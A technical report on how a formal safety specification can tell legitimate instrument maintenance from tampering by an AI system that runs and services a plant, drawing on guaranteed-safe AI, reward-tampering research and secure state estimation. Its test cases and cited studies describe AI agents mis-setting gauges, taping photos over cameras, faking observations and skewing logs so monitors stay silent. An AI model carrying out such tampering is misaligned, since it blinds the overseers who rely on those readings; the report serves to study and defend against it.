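# Telling legitimate instrument maintenance apart from tampering in a formal specification

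## Instruments, specifications and eight test cases

A safety specification for an AI system is a formal statement of what the system must or must not bring about. Many specifications concern the physical world, such as a requirement that the pressure in a tank stay below a limit, and people check them with instruments. An instrument here is any device or program whose output is evidence about whether a specification holds, such as a gauge, a camera, a log file or a detection program. Instruments need upkeep because lenses get dirty, gauges drift and parts wear out. Where an AI system already runs the facility, its owners may well let it service the instruments too.

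Maintenance and tampering involve the same kinds of act. Cleaning a camera changes what it shows, and so does covering it. A specification that bars an AI system from corrupting the evidence must therefore distinguish the two precisely enough for a proof. In ordinary speech, maintenance is the legitimate cleaning, calibrating, adjusting, repairing or replacing of an instrument, and tampering is changing an instrument, or what reaches it, so that its readings mislead. These definitions depend on the words "legitimate" and "mislead", which a formal definition would have to replace.

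### The three parts of a guaranteed-safe argument

The question is most acute in guaranteed safe AI, a family of approaches that Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* as an alternative to relying on tests. They argue that testers can miss a serious failure, and that a test result carries over only to situations similar enough to the tested ones. They propose building the case for safety from three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model. The guarantee can be a formal proof, an upper bound on the probability of a violation, or an estimate that converges on such a bound as computation grows.

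The formal version starts from a set of actions A, a set of world states S and a set of observations O.

- A policy π takes the history of observations and actions and returns a probability distribution over the next action.
- A world model m takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over the next observation and the next state. It returns a set because modellers cannot always put a single probability on what they do not know.
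- A specification ψ assigns to each pair of policy and world model a number between 0 and 1.
- A verifier computes or estimates ψ(π, m), and the system qualifies if the result lies in a permissible range.

This scheme deliberately separates states from observations. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that without a world model, one can verify only how a system's outputs relate to its inputs, whereas people usually care about outcomes, including outcomes that nobody observes directly. Because states are separate from observations, a specification can refer to the pressure in the tank itself without mentioning the gauge.

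However, the guarantee holds only relative to m. Dalrymple and colleagues give a bound for this. If the model has at most a probability p of being wrong at each step, a policy proven safe over n steps deserves a confidence of (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at one in ten thousand, that is about 90% over a thousand steps and about 37% over ten thousand. They suggest modelling the engineered parts of a system, including sensors, far more rigorously than its interactions with people. That is sound advice for a sensor as it left the factory, but an AI system that services the sensor can change the equation that describes it.

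### Where readings enter the argument

Readings matter first because the policy acts on them. A controller that closes a valve when a gauge shows 9.9 bar is only as reliable as the gauge, so the world model has to describe the gauge as well as the tank.

Runtime monitoring also depends on instruments, because a runtime monitor is a program that checks readings during operation and raises an alarm when they indicate a violation. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest watching the deployed system for signs that the world model is inaccurate and disabling the AI if they appear. They add that a trustworthy backup must then take over, since switching off the controller of a moving car is itself dangerous. Ammann kept this element in the May 2026 version of *Safeguarded AI*, the thesis of a programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. In that version, a monitor checks whether incoming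 observations fit the mathematical model of the environment, and in the more automated applications the proof covers the main controller, monitor and backup controller together. The 2024 version expressed hope for a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through verifiable "gatekeeper" frameworks. Ammann now thinks a timely international consensus is less likely and has shifted money towards tools for formal modelling and proof. She also expects that, as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will concentrate in the specifications and the assumptions around them. Those assumptions include how the instruments behave.

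*Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) treats the monitor as a statistical test, with the world model as the null hypothesis to be tested against incoming data. A single model learned from finite data is a poor null hypothesis because it is almost certainly wrong in some detail, so the monitor will almost certainly raise an alarm eventually. The paper therefore concentrates on robust models, which allow for a range of possible environments. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) starts from the specification instead. It describes monitors that engineers derive from formally stated properties, but cautions that some properties that can be verified beforehand cannot be monitored at runtime.

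Either kind of monitor depends on its inputs. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) describes a framework in which monitors read raw sensor feeds alongside the AI's outputs, and engineers stress-test the design beforehand with sensor dropouts, saturation and bias. Using raw feeds means the monitor doesn't rely only on the AI's interpretation of the data, but it doesn't stop the AI from adjusting the sensors themselves. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) adds that monitors, planners and recovery mechanisms may share the same sensors and so fail together. If the controller and the alarm both read one gauge, a wrong setting on that gauge gives both a false reading, and the alarm adds no protection against this fault.

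Learning is the remaining route. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss world models that a program infers from data, and they allow for training to continue while the system operates. The data are instrument readings, so if they come from a mis-set gauge, the next version of the model will contain the error. A proof made against that version can then be formally correct while its conclusion about the tank is false.

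Hardware can help to some extent. Dalrymple and colleagues describe sensors with a protocol guaranteed to reveal failure or tampering, and devices that erase their private keys when someone interferes with them. But an engineer still has to decide which physical events trigger the erasure, because a seal that reacts whenever the casing is opened will react to repairs as well as sabotage.

### A model of measurement

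Write X for the measured quantity, the feature of the world that the instrument is meant to report, and Y for the reading. The reading depends on X and on the instrument condition Θ, which collects everything about the instrument that fixes how its readings depend on the world: offset, sensitivity, cleanliness, position. In symbols,

Y = h(X, Θ).

The simplest case is a gauge with a constant error,

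Y = X + b + N,

where b is the offset and N is random noise that averages to zero. If b is 0.6 and the true pressure is 9.8 bar, the gauge shows about 10.4. In the terms of the formal definition above, X and Θ both belong to the state S, while Y belongs to the observations O. A specification can therefore mention Θ, and the world model has to say how the AI's actions move it.

Every form of service acts on Θ or on what lies between X and the instrument. Cleaning a lens makes the image depend more sharply on the scene. Adjusting a gauge changes b. A repair may change several parameters at once, and a replacement changes all of Θ and sometimes the function h as well, for example when the new device works on a different principle. Tampering acts on the same things. A saboteur can turn the same screw as the technician, or leave the instrument alone and block, divert or imitate what reaches it.

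Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, make a similar distinction for agents that learn from a reward signal. Their reward function also has parameters, which they too write as Θ, and an agent may be able to influence them. They separate interference with the implemented reward function from interference with the information that the function receives about the world. They informally describe both problems as "inappropriately influencing" something. They define precisely where the influence occurs, but rely on the word "inappropriately" to distinguish maintenance from tampering.

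### Calibration and adjustment

Most people use "recalibration" for two operations that metrologists distinguish. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) defines one of them, calibration, as a two-step operation. The first step establishes how an instrument's indications relate to the values that measurement standards provide, including the uncertainties of both. The second uses that relation to obtain a measurement result from an indication. Calibration does not change the instrument. If a gauge shows 10.6 when the applied pressure is known to be 10.0, the technician records an offset of 0.6, and whoever reads the gauge afterwards subtracts it.

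Adjustment, by contrast, changes the instrument. JCGM's entry *Adjustment of a measuring system* defines it as a set of operations carried out so that the system gives prescribed indications for given values of the quantity being measured. Re-zeroing, which removes an offset, is one type. According to the entry, the system must be calibrated before adjustment and usually again afterwards. A draft fourth edition of the vocabulary, ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026), was open for voting from April to July 2026 and still lists calibration and adjustment as separate entries.

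In the notation above, calibration improves the observer's knowledge of Θ, and adjustment changes Θ. The distinction is less clear when software applies the correction. Suppose the gauge keeps its offset of 0.6 and the monitoring program subtracts 0.6 from every reading. The gauge is unchanged, but the alarm receives a lower number. A program whose output serves as evidence is itself an instrument, so editing the correction adjusts that program, and a rule that covers only the hardware would miss it. An AI system that is allowed to calibrate but not adjust could also mislead people by writing a false certificate.

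### Two simple rules that fail

The most cautious rule, that the AI must never change Θ, means that nobody corrects instrument drift if only the AI services the plant. JCGM's entry *Instrumental drift* describes drift as a change in indication over time that comes from the instrument's own properties, not from the measured quantity or any recognized outside influence. If a gauge gains 0.05 bar a month, after a year it reads 0.6 bar too high, and an alarm set at 10.0 bar sounds whenever the true pressure passes 9.4. A gauge that loses 0.05 bar a month is worse, because after a year the alarm stays silent until the true pressure passes 10.6 bar.

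One could also read the rule as requiring Θ itself to stay constant. It then requires service to cancel the drift, and a statement of the value to which Θ should return. The natural candidate is the value on the day of installation, but that choice preserves any error the gauge arrived with and forbids replacing a poor instrument with a better one.

The opposite rule permits any change, so for every pressure some offset keeps the alarm quiet. For example, with the tank at 14 bar, an offset of −5 gives a reading of 9. A specification that limits the true pressure would still apply, and a proof against a correct world model would still protect the tank. But the monitor could no longer be relied on to show that the model is incorrect, which was the reason for having it. The permissive rule may also give the AI a reason to interfere. Everitt and colleagues define an agent as having an instrumental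 goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event in turn raises the agent's observed reward. An AI system that can reach the gauge and whose training penalizes alarms meets both conditions.

So the specification needs one clause about the pressure and another, which is harder to write, about what the AI may do to the instruments and to whatever reaches them.

### The plant and the cases

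The following plant was invented for this report, with round numbers to keep the arithmetic short. An AI system runs and services a tank whose pressure must stay at or below 10.0 bar. Gauges report the pressure, an alarm sounds when a reading exceeds 10.0 bar, and a camera shows whether a valve is open or closed. Eight acts on the instruments serve as tests for any proposed definition of tampering.

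- (A) The AI wipes a fouled lens. The error rate in telling an open valve from a closed one falls from 30% to 10%.
- (B) The AI re-zeroes a gauge that reads 0.6 too high. The true pressure is 9.8, the reading falls from 10.4 to 9.8, and the alarm stops.
- (C) The AI makes the same adjustment to an accurate gauge. The true pressure is 10.4, the reading falls to 9.8, and the alarm stops.
- (D) The AI installs a replacement gauge that reports megapascals. A pressure of 10.4 bar now reads 1.04, and the alarm never sounds.
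- (E) The AI tapes a photograph of a closed valve in front of the camera.
- (F) The AI takes a gauge offline for an hour for a bench test.
- (G) Of ten gauges, the AI re-zeroes only those that read high.
- (H) The AI retunes a detector, a program that judges from vibration whether the tank is over its limit. Its misses rise from 5% to 10% of real violations, and its false alarms fall from 20% to 5% of safe checks.

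The verdicts that follow are based on common sense, not a survey. Most people would call A, B and F maintenance. Wiping the lens in A leads to fewer mistakes, and the gauge in B ends up showing the true pressure. Case F is less clear because its gauge provides no evidence for an hour, but a bench test is how one learns that a gauge has an offset. Fewer people would call F maintenance if that gauge were the only one in service and the AI chose to test it while the tank was filling.

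Cases C and E look like tampering to nearly everyone. In C, the offset moves from 0 to −0.6, so the alarm stays silent until the true pressure exceeds 10.6. The screw turn and the displayed numbers are the same as in B, so a definition has to refer to something beyond the readings. In E, the camera works perfectly and accurately records what is in front of its lens, so a rule that protected only Θ would allow the photograph.

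*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) gives part of this problem a formal name. A measurement is blind to a failure if, while the system is failing, its value is indistinguishable from a healthy system's and no other signal flags the discrepancy. Case C fits this definition as long as no second gauge still shows 10.4. Case E fits when the valve is actually open and nothing else reveals it. But a gauge jammed at 9.8 by corrosion also fits, so the definition covers misleading evidence whether or not anyone tampered with it.

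People would disagree about D, G and H. The new gauge in D may be more accurate than the old one, and a reader who knows the unit can recover the pressure in bar by multiplying by ten. But the alarm compares numbers without checking their units, so it would now sound only at 100 bar. Some would call this a botched repair and others tampering, and many would first ask whether the AI knew what unit the alarm expected.

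In G each adjustment is as sound as the one in B, but the AI's choice of which gauges to correct causes a problem. Suppose five gauges read 0.6 high, five read 0.6 low, and the operator averages all ten, so the errors cancel. Once the AI has corrected the five high gauges, the average reads 0.3 too low, and a true pressure of 10.2 appears as 9.9. This happens even though the average size of the individual gauges' errors has halved, from 0.6 to 0.3.

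The retuning in Case H reduces false alarms but misses more violations. If the tank is over its limit in 1% of checks, then over 10,000 checks the retuning cuts false alarms from 1,980 to 495 and raises missed violations from 5 to 10. That is 297 fewer false alarms for each additional missed violation, so the change is good for an operator only if they consider one missed violation less bad than 297 false alarms.

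## Why readings alone cannot separate repair from tampering

Cases B and C show that no rule against tampering can be right every time if a program applies it using only the plant's own records, which are the instruments' readings and a log of the AI's actions. Such a rule would be the easiest kind to enforce.

### The argument from cases B and C

In case B the true pressure is 9.8 bar and the gauge reads 0.6 bar too high. In case C the true pressure is 10.4 bar and the gauge is accurate. The gauge therefore reads 10.4 bar in both cases.

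1. The readings before the act are the same. The gauge shows 10.4 in both cases.
2. The act is the same. The AI turns the screw so that every later reading is 0.6 lower.
3. The readings after the act are the same. The gauge shows 9.8 and the alarm is silent.
4. The rule takes only readings and actions as inputs.

A rule based only on the readings must give the same verdict in B and C, because the readings are identical. It therefore either permits the tampering in C or blocks the repair in B.

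In the gauge model, Y = X + b + N, adding any amount to the pressure X and subtracting it from the offset b leaves the reading Y unchanged. A reading of 10.4 alone therefore doesn't exclude any pressure, because every pressure has an offset that would produce that reading.

This still holds when the readings are noisy or the rule is partly random. If the noise N has the same distribution in both cases, the rule allows the re-zeroing with the same probability r in both. It therefore permits the tampering with probability r and blocks the repair with probability 1 − r. These error rates add up to 100%, so a stricter rule permits less tampering only by blocking more repairs.

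### Longer histories, physics and a second gauge

The first premise holds even when a plant has months of readings. Suppose a gauge's reading rose by 0.05 a month, from 9.8 to 10.4 over a year. Either a drifting gauge or a slow rise in the tank's pressure would produce this record. A longer history helps only someone who already knows, from a source other than the readings, how pressures or offsets behave. For example, a jump of 0.6 just after somebody knocked the gauge suggests an offset, because a knock can shift a gauge but hardly changes the pressure in a tank.

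The physics of the plant can supply such knowledge. Suppose an outlet is open and, in the world model, the pressure above atmospheric, which the gauge reports, falls by 10% a minute. In case B the true pressure goes from 9.8 to 8.82, so a gauge with a constant offset of 0.6 goes from 10.4 to 9.42. In case C the gauge goes from 10.4 to 9.36. Because the drop is a tenth of the true starting pressure, a drop of 0.98 means the pressure started at 9.8, and a drop of 1.04 means it started at 10.4.

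This works only if the error is a constant offset. A gauge whose sensitivity is about 6% too high also shows 10.4 and then 9.36 when the true pressure is 9.8 and then 8.82, exactly as in C. Correcting that gauge's sensitivity is a repair, while making the same correction to an accurate gauge is tampering, so two cases again have identical records. If the pressure is steady, there is no drop to measure.

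Engineers who maintain large sensor networks face the same limit. Some use blind calibration, which *Self-Calibration Methods for Uncontrolled Environments in Sensor Networks* (2019) describes as calibration without controlled stimuli or high-quality ground truth. It usually relies on a known mathematical relation among the sensors' true values. Even with that relation, according to *Reference-free Calibration in Sensor Networks* (2018), it recovers the calibration parameters only up to a common scale factor and loses the offsets completely, unless the engineers make stronger assumptions. *On the choice of reference in offset calibration* (2022) uses the same kind of relation for sensors with unknown offsets. For several gauges on one tank, the known relation is that their true values are equal. Comparing the gauges shows how their offsets differ, but an offset they all share looks just like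 a change in pressure.

A second gauge therefore doesn't show whether the first is accurate either. If one gauge shows 10.4 and the other 9.8, at least one is wrong, but the first may read 0.6 too high or the second 0.6 too low. Adjusting the gauges to match each other wouldn't necessarily make them correct. *Distributed Blind Calibration via Output Synchronization in Lossy Sensor Networks* (2013) reports a simulation in which ten sensors did this and settled close to the correct values. However, the simulated errors were initially scattered around the correct values, so they could largely cancel. Ten gauges that all read high would presumably settle on a reading that is too high. When the simulation included one accurate sensor as a reference, the network converged on it.

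The second premise fails if the AI first applies a known pressure to the gauge, as a technician would. The test would show an error of 0.6 in B and none in C, so the records would differ. But the rule would then depend on the applied pressure matching its label. The third premise may fail later, for example if the tank in C ruptures, but that is too late for a rule that has to judge the adjustment.

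### Going by the likelier explanation

A rule could accept some errors and go by whichever explanation is more probable. Suppose the pressure should be 9.8 bar. In 5% of checks the gauge has an offset of 0.6, in 1% the tank has a real excess of 0.6 bar, and the two occur independently. A reading of 10.4 then means that exactly one of them has occurred, since both together would give 11.0. The two explanations have these weights:

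- offset and no excess: 0.05 × 0.99 = 0.0495
- excess and no offset: 0.01 × 0.95 = 0.0095

The probability of a real excess is 0.0095 divided by the total of 0.059, or about 16%. An AI that re-zeroes the gauge at every such reading will therefore make a proper repair about five times out of six and hide a real excess the other time. Always re-zeroing is worthwhile only if hiding a real excess is less than about five times as bad as leaving a faulty gauge uncorrected, which is for the plant's owners to judge.

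The result depends heavily on the priors. If real excesses occur in 0.1% of checks, the risk falls to about 2%, and if they are as common as offsets, it rises to 50%. The result also assumes that excesses and offsets occur independently, but a heat wave might raise the pressure and shift the gauge together.

An engineer would normally take these figures from the plant's own records, which the AI helps to write. In 10,000 checks, the AI would see about 590 readings of 10.4, of which 95 would be real excesses. If it re-zeroed the gauge each time and logged an offset, the log would show 590 offsets and none of those 95 excesses. Even if the AI followed the rule and honestly recorded what it concluded, anyone who re-estimated the priors from that log would conclude that re-zeroing is almost always right.

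The AI also influences how often real excesses occur. If it starts running the tank closer to the limit, they become more frequent, but the rule still uses the old 1%. Figures from the manufacturer's tests, or from the years before the AI took over, are harder for it to influence, but they go out of date as the gauges age and the plant's operation changes.

### Outvoting the faulty instruments

Redundancy avoids the need for priors of this kind. Suppose n gauges measure the pressure in one tank, noise is negligible, and at most k gauges are wrong, by any amount. At least n − k gauges then show the true value. A second value would be possible only if another n − k gauges showed it, which would require 2(n − k) gauges. That is more than n if n is at least 2k + 1, so only one value is possible. If n is only 2k, half the gauges may show 9.8 and half 10.4, and the readings can't settle which value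 is correct.

If at most one of three gauges can be wrong, readings of 10.4, 9.8 and 9.8 mean the true pressure is 9.8, and re-zeroing the first gauge is a repair. If all three show 10.4, the true pressure is 10.4, and re-zeroing any of them is tampering. With five gauges, of which at most two can be wrong, readings of 10.4, 10.4, 9.8, 9.8 and 9.8 also mean the true pressure is 9.8.

The number k is an assumption that the readings can't confirm. If three of the five gauges share the same error, the vote gives the wrong value, and an AI following the rule will mis-set the two accurate gauges. Gauges can share an error because they came from the same batch, or because the same AI adjusted them all. An AI that services every gauge can in principle make every gauge wrong, and then no number of gauges is enough.

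Servicing several gauges at once uses up the same margin, even if the work is honest. If the service is announced, the monitor can ignore those gauges, but at least 2k + 1 others must remain. Taking one of five gauges offline for a bench test, as in case F, reduces the number of wrong gauges the monitor can tolerate from two to one. With three gauges, the same test reduces it from one to zero. If the service is unannounced, each gauge the AI adjusts has to be counted among the k that may be wrong, which adds two to the number of gauges required. Two unannounced adjustments among five gauges therefore leave no room for an ordinary fault. Requiring the AI to announce each service reduces the number of gauges needed by about one for every gauge under service.

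### When the instruments measure different things

Few plants have five gauges on one tank, but many have flow meters, thermometers and other instruments whose readings depend on the pressure indirectly. Control theorists study how to use them under the name of secure state estimation, which *Sparsity in control problems* (2026) describes as a prominent research direction. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, worked out when a plant's state can be recovered despite wrong sensors. In their basic model,

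x(t+1) = A x(t) and y(t) = C x(t) + e(t).

Here x(t) lists the plant's physical quantities at time t, the matrix A describes how they evolve, C describes how correct instruments report them, and e(t) contains the errors. At most k instruments have errors, which may take any value at any time.

A system is observable if correct readings over time determine its state. Fawzi and his co-authors proved that the state can be recovered despite k wrong instruments exactly when any two different states would eventually give different correct readings on more than 2k instruments. *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks* (Shoukry and Tabuada, 2013) expresses this condition as a form of sparse observability, meaning that the system must stay observable after any 2k instruments are removed. If all the instruments measure one constant quantity, the condition is again that there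 must be at least 2k + 1 of them.

The proof that the condition is necessary uses a larger version of B and C. Suppose only 2k instruments would read differently in two states of the plant. Divide them into two groups of k, and let the first group show the readings for the first state and the second group show the readings for the second. Whichever state the plant is in, only one group is wrong, so k faults are enough to explain the same readings in either state.

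The theorem also limits how much a longer record can help. Fawzi and colleagues show that one can correct for errors in fewer than half of the instruments, however long the record, and that this number doesn't increase once the record has as many time steps as the plant has state variables. One gauge was enough for the draining tank only because the offset was constant. Fawzi and colleagues let the error vary freely, which includes a sensitivity error on a falling pressure.

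They assume the set of wrong instruments is unknown but fixed, because an attacker needs much longer to capture a sensor than the algorithm needs to estimate the state. This assumption fits an AI technician poorly, because an AI that services every instrument in the plant has routine access to all of them and could change which ones are wrong from hour to hour.

When there are too few instruments to determine the plant's state, the AI can still run the plant safely without knowing which sensor is wrong. Tan, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks*, calculate every state that fits the readings with at most k wrong sensors, and look for control actions that are safe for all of them. The list of possible states is finite if the plant stays observable after any k sensors are removed. If two gauges show 10.4 and 9.8 bar and at most one is wrong, the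 pressure could be either value, so the AI would lower it by at least 0.4 bar before touching either gauge. The method treats faults and attacks alike, and *Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks* (2025) extends it to nonlinear plants.

A monitor needs even less information, because it only has to determine whether the plant is over the limit. If two gauges show 9.4 and 9.8, and both readings are on the same side of the limit, it doesn't matter which is right. In *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, a preprint on mobile networks, Al-Eryani (2026) proves a version of the 2k condition for this weaker requirement, assuming no measurement noise. If a set of channels doesn't meet the condition, every monitor that relies on them must sometimes miss an unsafe state or interrupt a safe one. In Al-Eryani's example, three trusted channels,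 which the adversary could not influence, raised the number of corrupt channels the monitor could tolerate from two to six.

These methods protect the tank, which matters most, but they don't fix the faulty gauge. Whenever the gauges disagree, the owners lose production until someone decides which one to adjust.

### The no-free-lunch theorem for corrupted rewards

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) reached a similar result for agents that learn from rewards. In its model, every state has a true reward between 0 and 1, and a corruption function turns it into the reward the agent observes. A policy's regret is the true reward it loses compared with a policy chosen in full knowledge of the environment.

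The theorem assumes that the agent can't rule out any assignment of true rewards to states or any corruption function. Under that assumption, even the best policy has a worst-case regret at least half that of the worst policy.

In their proof, Everitt and his co-authors pair each environment with a partner in which a true reward of r becomes 1 − r. They adjust the corruption function to keep the observed rewards the same, so the agent can't tell the two environments apart and behaves the same way in both. One of their examples is a household robot that gets the maximum observed reward by standing in the shower, where water short-circuits its sensor. Suppose it has 100 steps to divide between showering and baking. In one environment, baking has a true reward of 1 per step and showering has 0, and in the partner these rewards are swapped. If the robot bakes for g steps, its regret is 100 −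 g in the first environment and g in the second. At least one of these is 50 or more, which is at least half the worst possible policy's regret of 100.

Everitt and colleagues don't find this surprising, since unrestricted corruption removes any connection between observed and true rewards. The theorem is more useful for finding out which restrictions help. Everitt and colleagues show that limiting the number of corrupt states is not enough by itself. They construct environments with such a limit, where high true rewards are common and the agent can move freely, and test an agent that uses observed rewards only as evidence about the true ones. For almost any prior, the agent's worst-case long-run regret is still close to the maximum. With 100 states open to corruption, it is 0.99 per step out of a possible 1.

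In another of their examples, two hypotheses fit the observations equally well, and only one involves corruption. The agent considers corruption less likely and acts on that belief, so it suffers the maximum regret if the corruption is real. The pressure calculation above has the same weakness, because an AI that always trusts the 5% and the 1% will be wrong whenever the rarer explanation is true.

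Extra data can solve the problem if the agent can learn about the reward of one state while it is in another. Suppose at most q states are corrupt. Everitt and his co-authors prove that the agent can learn all the true rewards if each state's reward is visible from a state known to be free of corruption, or from more than 2q states. The second condition works by majority vote and matches the 2k + 1 bound. The first corresponds to a trusted test bench. Their example is an agent back in the laboratory, where a person carefully evaluates its situation. They leave open what happens if the agent's actions can alter the corruption function, which an AI does whenever it adjusts a gauge.

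### What a definition has to import

A formal specification can still distinguish B from C, because it can refer to the offset itself. A clause such as "re-zero a gauge only if its offset is not zero" classifies both correctly. The AI's policy and the monitor have difficulty telling the two apart because they receive only observations.

Suppose a policy re-zeroes a single gauge whenever it shows 10.4. If the world model includes both cases, a verifier that checks compliance in every possible state will reject the policy because of C. If the modellers excluded C, perhaps by assuming that the controller never lets the pressure exceed 10.0 bar, the policy passes, but the proof's guarantee depends on that assumption being true. A policy that first gathers more evidence can pass without excluding C, provided the world model describes that evidence as reliable.

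Formal models of attacks also contain assumptions of this sort. In *A Formal Approach to Physics-Based Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Lanotte, Merro and colleagues (2019) count an attack as harmless if the plant's observable behaviour under attack could also have occurred without it. They treat the part of the plant's description that covers how its sensors measure and how large their errors can be as static. They note in a footnote that this information is actually updated periodically, say every six months, to allow for drift. The model therefore leaves out the maintenance that keeps its description of the plant accurate.

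Every definition of tampering that classifies both B and C correctly needs some fact that is not in the readings or the log. That fact might be the true pressure as the world model describes it, the range of behaviour the designers intended, or a reference standard, which somebody has to check in turn. The definitions differ in which of these they take as given, and in how easily an AI system that services the plant could change it.

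## Tampering as departure from the designers' intended range

The designers of an instrument usually know how they meant its readings to follow the world, which can't be learned from the readings alone. Everitt and colleagues based a definition of tampering on this intent in their 2021 paper on reward tampering. They considered an agent whose reward function, the program that computes its reward, receives information about the world only through observations. Such a program relies on an assumed relationship between the observations and the features of the world that matter for the task. Some variation in this relationship is harmless. For example, if the agent and the reward function share a camera, the relationship changes when the agent turns its head. The agent tampers when it changes the relationship "beyond its intended range of variation".

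In their formal version an observation is O(S; Θ), where S describes the task-relevant features and Θ fixes how the observation depends on them. This has the same form as Y = h(X, Θ). If I is the set of values that the designers intend Θ to take, the definition reads:

An AI system tampers if it influences Θ so that Θ takes a value outside I.

Under this definition, a change counts as tampering only if the AI causes it. If a gauge corrodes until its offset leaves I, it has failed, but nobody has tampered with it. The AI's reasons for making a change don't matter. But to apply the definition, somebody has to choose the features X, specify what belongs to Θ, and supply I.

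### An agent that fakes its own view

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the definition with a small grid in which an agent should push diamonds, but not rocks, into a goal area. The agent sees only four nearby tiles, and the reward function counts the diamonds in the latest observation of the goal area. Two special tiles control Θ. Each visit to one adds a fake diamond to the agent's view, and each visit to the other adds a fake rock. The fakes follow the agent around, so Everitt and colleagues compare them to pictures taped to the camera lens. The agent gets the most observed reward by filling all four visible tiles with fake diamonds and walking to the goal area, without having to move any real diamonds.

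If the agent tries to add a fifth fake, all the fakes disappear and its vision clears. The fifth visit is the same act as the first four, but it returns Θ to the intended range. The definition forbids the first four visits and permits the fifth because its criterion is whether Θ ends up in that range.

That gets harder when a repair takes several steps. Suppose an accident has left two fakes in view. The agent needs three visits to clear them, and the first two only add more fakes. Under a literal reading of the definition, those two visits count as tampering, although the agent has no other way to restore its sight. Real repairs also pass through bad states, since a technician may have to dismantle a gauge to fix it. A workable rule would either apply only to the finished repair or include the intermediate states in I, with a time limit. The bench test in case F needs the same allowance.

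### Intended-RF conditions

Everitt and colleagues use a companion definition for tampering with the reward function itself. They distinguish the intended reward function from the implemented one, which can change over time. They then add "intended-RF conditions" (RF stands for reward function), represented as a subset of all state-action pairs, to describe the behaviour that the designers assumed when they set up the reward function.

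In a second version of the grid, two tiles hold the reward function's weights for rocks and diamonds, and each weight flips between −1 and +1 when the agent steps on its tile. At the start the weights wrongly favour rocks. If the agent passes the user's tile, the user sets them to −1 for rocks and +1 for diamonds. The conditions are that the agent doesn't walk around the user or visit the weight tiles. An ordinary reward-maximizing agent sets both weights to +1 and collects everything.

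These conditions restrict how the agent acts, whereas a range for Θ restricts only the result, so an agent can stay within the range and still break a condition. An agent that flipped both weights itself would end up with exactly the intended reward function, but it would have broken a condition. An agent that avoids the user also breaks one, even though it changes no weight. In the plant, an AI that keeps the technician away from a drifting gauge hasn't changed Θ, so a range can't rule out its behavior, but a condition could.

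Everitt and his co-authors acknowledge that tampering with a reward function "cannot be determined in a standard MDP". An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the usual mathematical description of an agent's environment, consisting of states, actions, the probabilities of moving between states, and rewards. It doesn't record that two of the tiles count as the reward function, or that the designers assumed the agent would pass the user. One person could draw this grid to study tampering, and another could draw it as a puzzle in which players are supposed to find the switches. The two MDPs would be identical, but flipping the weights would be tampering only in the first.

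Later formal work adds the missing labels by hand. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) aims to remove an agent's incentive to control "delicate" parts of the world, which are easy to manipulate and hard to write a reward for. It assumes an MDP whose state is already divided into a robust part and a delicate part.

Even when the true feedback is known, someone still has to label which corruption counts as tampering. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated world in which feedback reaches the agent through physical objects. A pair of blocks stores a number as the distance between them. If the agent shifts the base block, every later reading is wrong by a constant amount. The simulator has access to both the value the feedback program wrote and the value the agent read, so it can measure the corruption exactly. Even so, Kumar and colleagues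 say they have no principled way to distinguish an agent that actively tampers from one that fails to preserve the conditions the mechanism needs. They recommend comparing an agent's corruption and task performance with those of a baseline design.

Other authors also rely on intent or design. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) describes such interventions as decoupling a reward from its "intended referent". In sensor security, *SoK* (2025) requires a measurement to reflect the physical quantity correctly "according to its design function". A verifier cannot tell from either phrase which quantity the reward or measurement should track.

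### The photograph in case E

The definition refers to task-relevant features because of cases like E, where a picture sits in front of a camera. Everitt and colleagues point out that such a picture often leaves the camera's relation to the full state of the world unchanged. The image still shows whatever is in front of the lens. The picture changes only how the image relates to the task-relevant feature.

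They loosely define the relationship by what would happen to the observation if someone changed the feature. Opening the valve would change the image before the AI tapes up the photograph, but not afterwards. For the definition to capture this, Θ has to include everything other than the valve that determines how the image depends on the valve, which means both the camera and whatever stands in front of it. Any range that requires the image to respond to the valve then rules out case E, even if the valve is closed and the photograph is currently accurate.

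The verdict depends on the designers having chosen the valve's position as the feature. If they had installed the camera to record who approaches the valve and what they do there, footage of the AI taping up a photograph would be a correct record, at least until the photograph covered the lens. The designers also can't reduce the choice to a list of forbidden objects. *MONA* (2025) uses a grid in which an agent should push a block into a hole, and a camera ends the episode once it detects a block going in. The agent can push a block in front of the camera and then collect the reward more than once. Because the agent's job is to push blocks, a useful range has to specify which block positions obstruct the camera's view.

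### Cases B and C

Whether the definition separates B from C depends on what Θ contains. The gauge's offset b is the sum of the screw's setting s and the drift d. In case B, d is 0.6, and the AI turns the screw from s = 0 to s = −0.6, which brings b to 0. In case C, d is 0, so the same turn brings b to −0.6.

Suppose I is a range for s. This is practical for designers because they can read s off the screw, whereas b is the difference between the reading and the true pressure. In the 2019 version of their paper, Everitt and colleagues noted that designers can easily give an agent its current reward function, but not the relationship between the world and the agent's observations, which is usually complex and outside their control. A range of 0.5 bar either side of zero forbids C. It also forbids B, because the gauge has drifted by 0.6 for external reasons and the AI has to move it back by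 the same amount. A range of 0.6 permits both. Because s takes the same values in B and C, no fixed range for s can separate them, just as no rule based on the readings could. A limit on the size of each change also fails, because the AI could carry out C in six turns of 0.1.

Now suppose I is a range for b, say 0.1 bar either side of zero. B ends inside this range and C ends outside it, so both verdicts are right. But an offset of zero means the gauge shows the true pressure on average, so the designers have defined the range by reference to the true pressure. Their intent adds only the tolerance of 0.1 bar.

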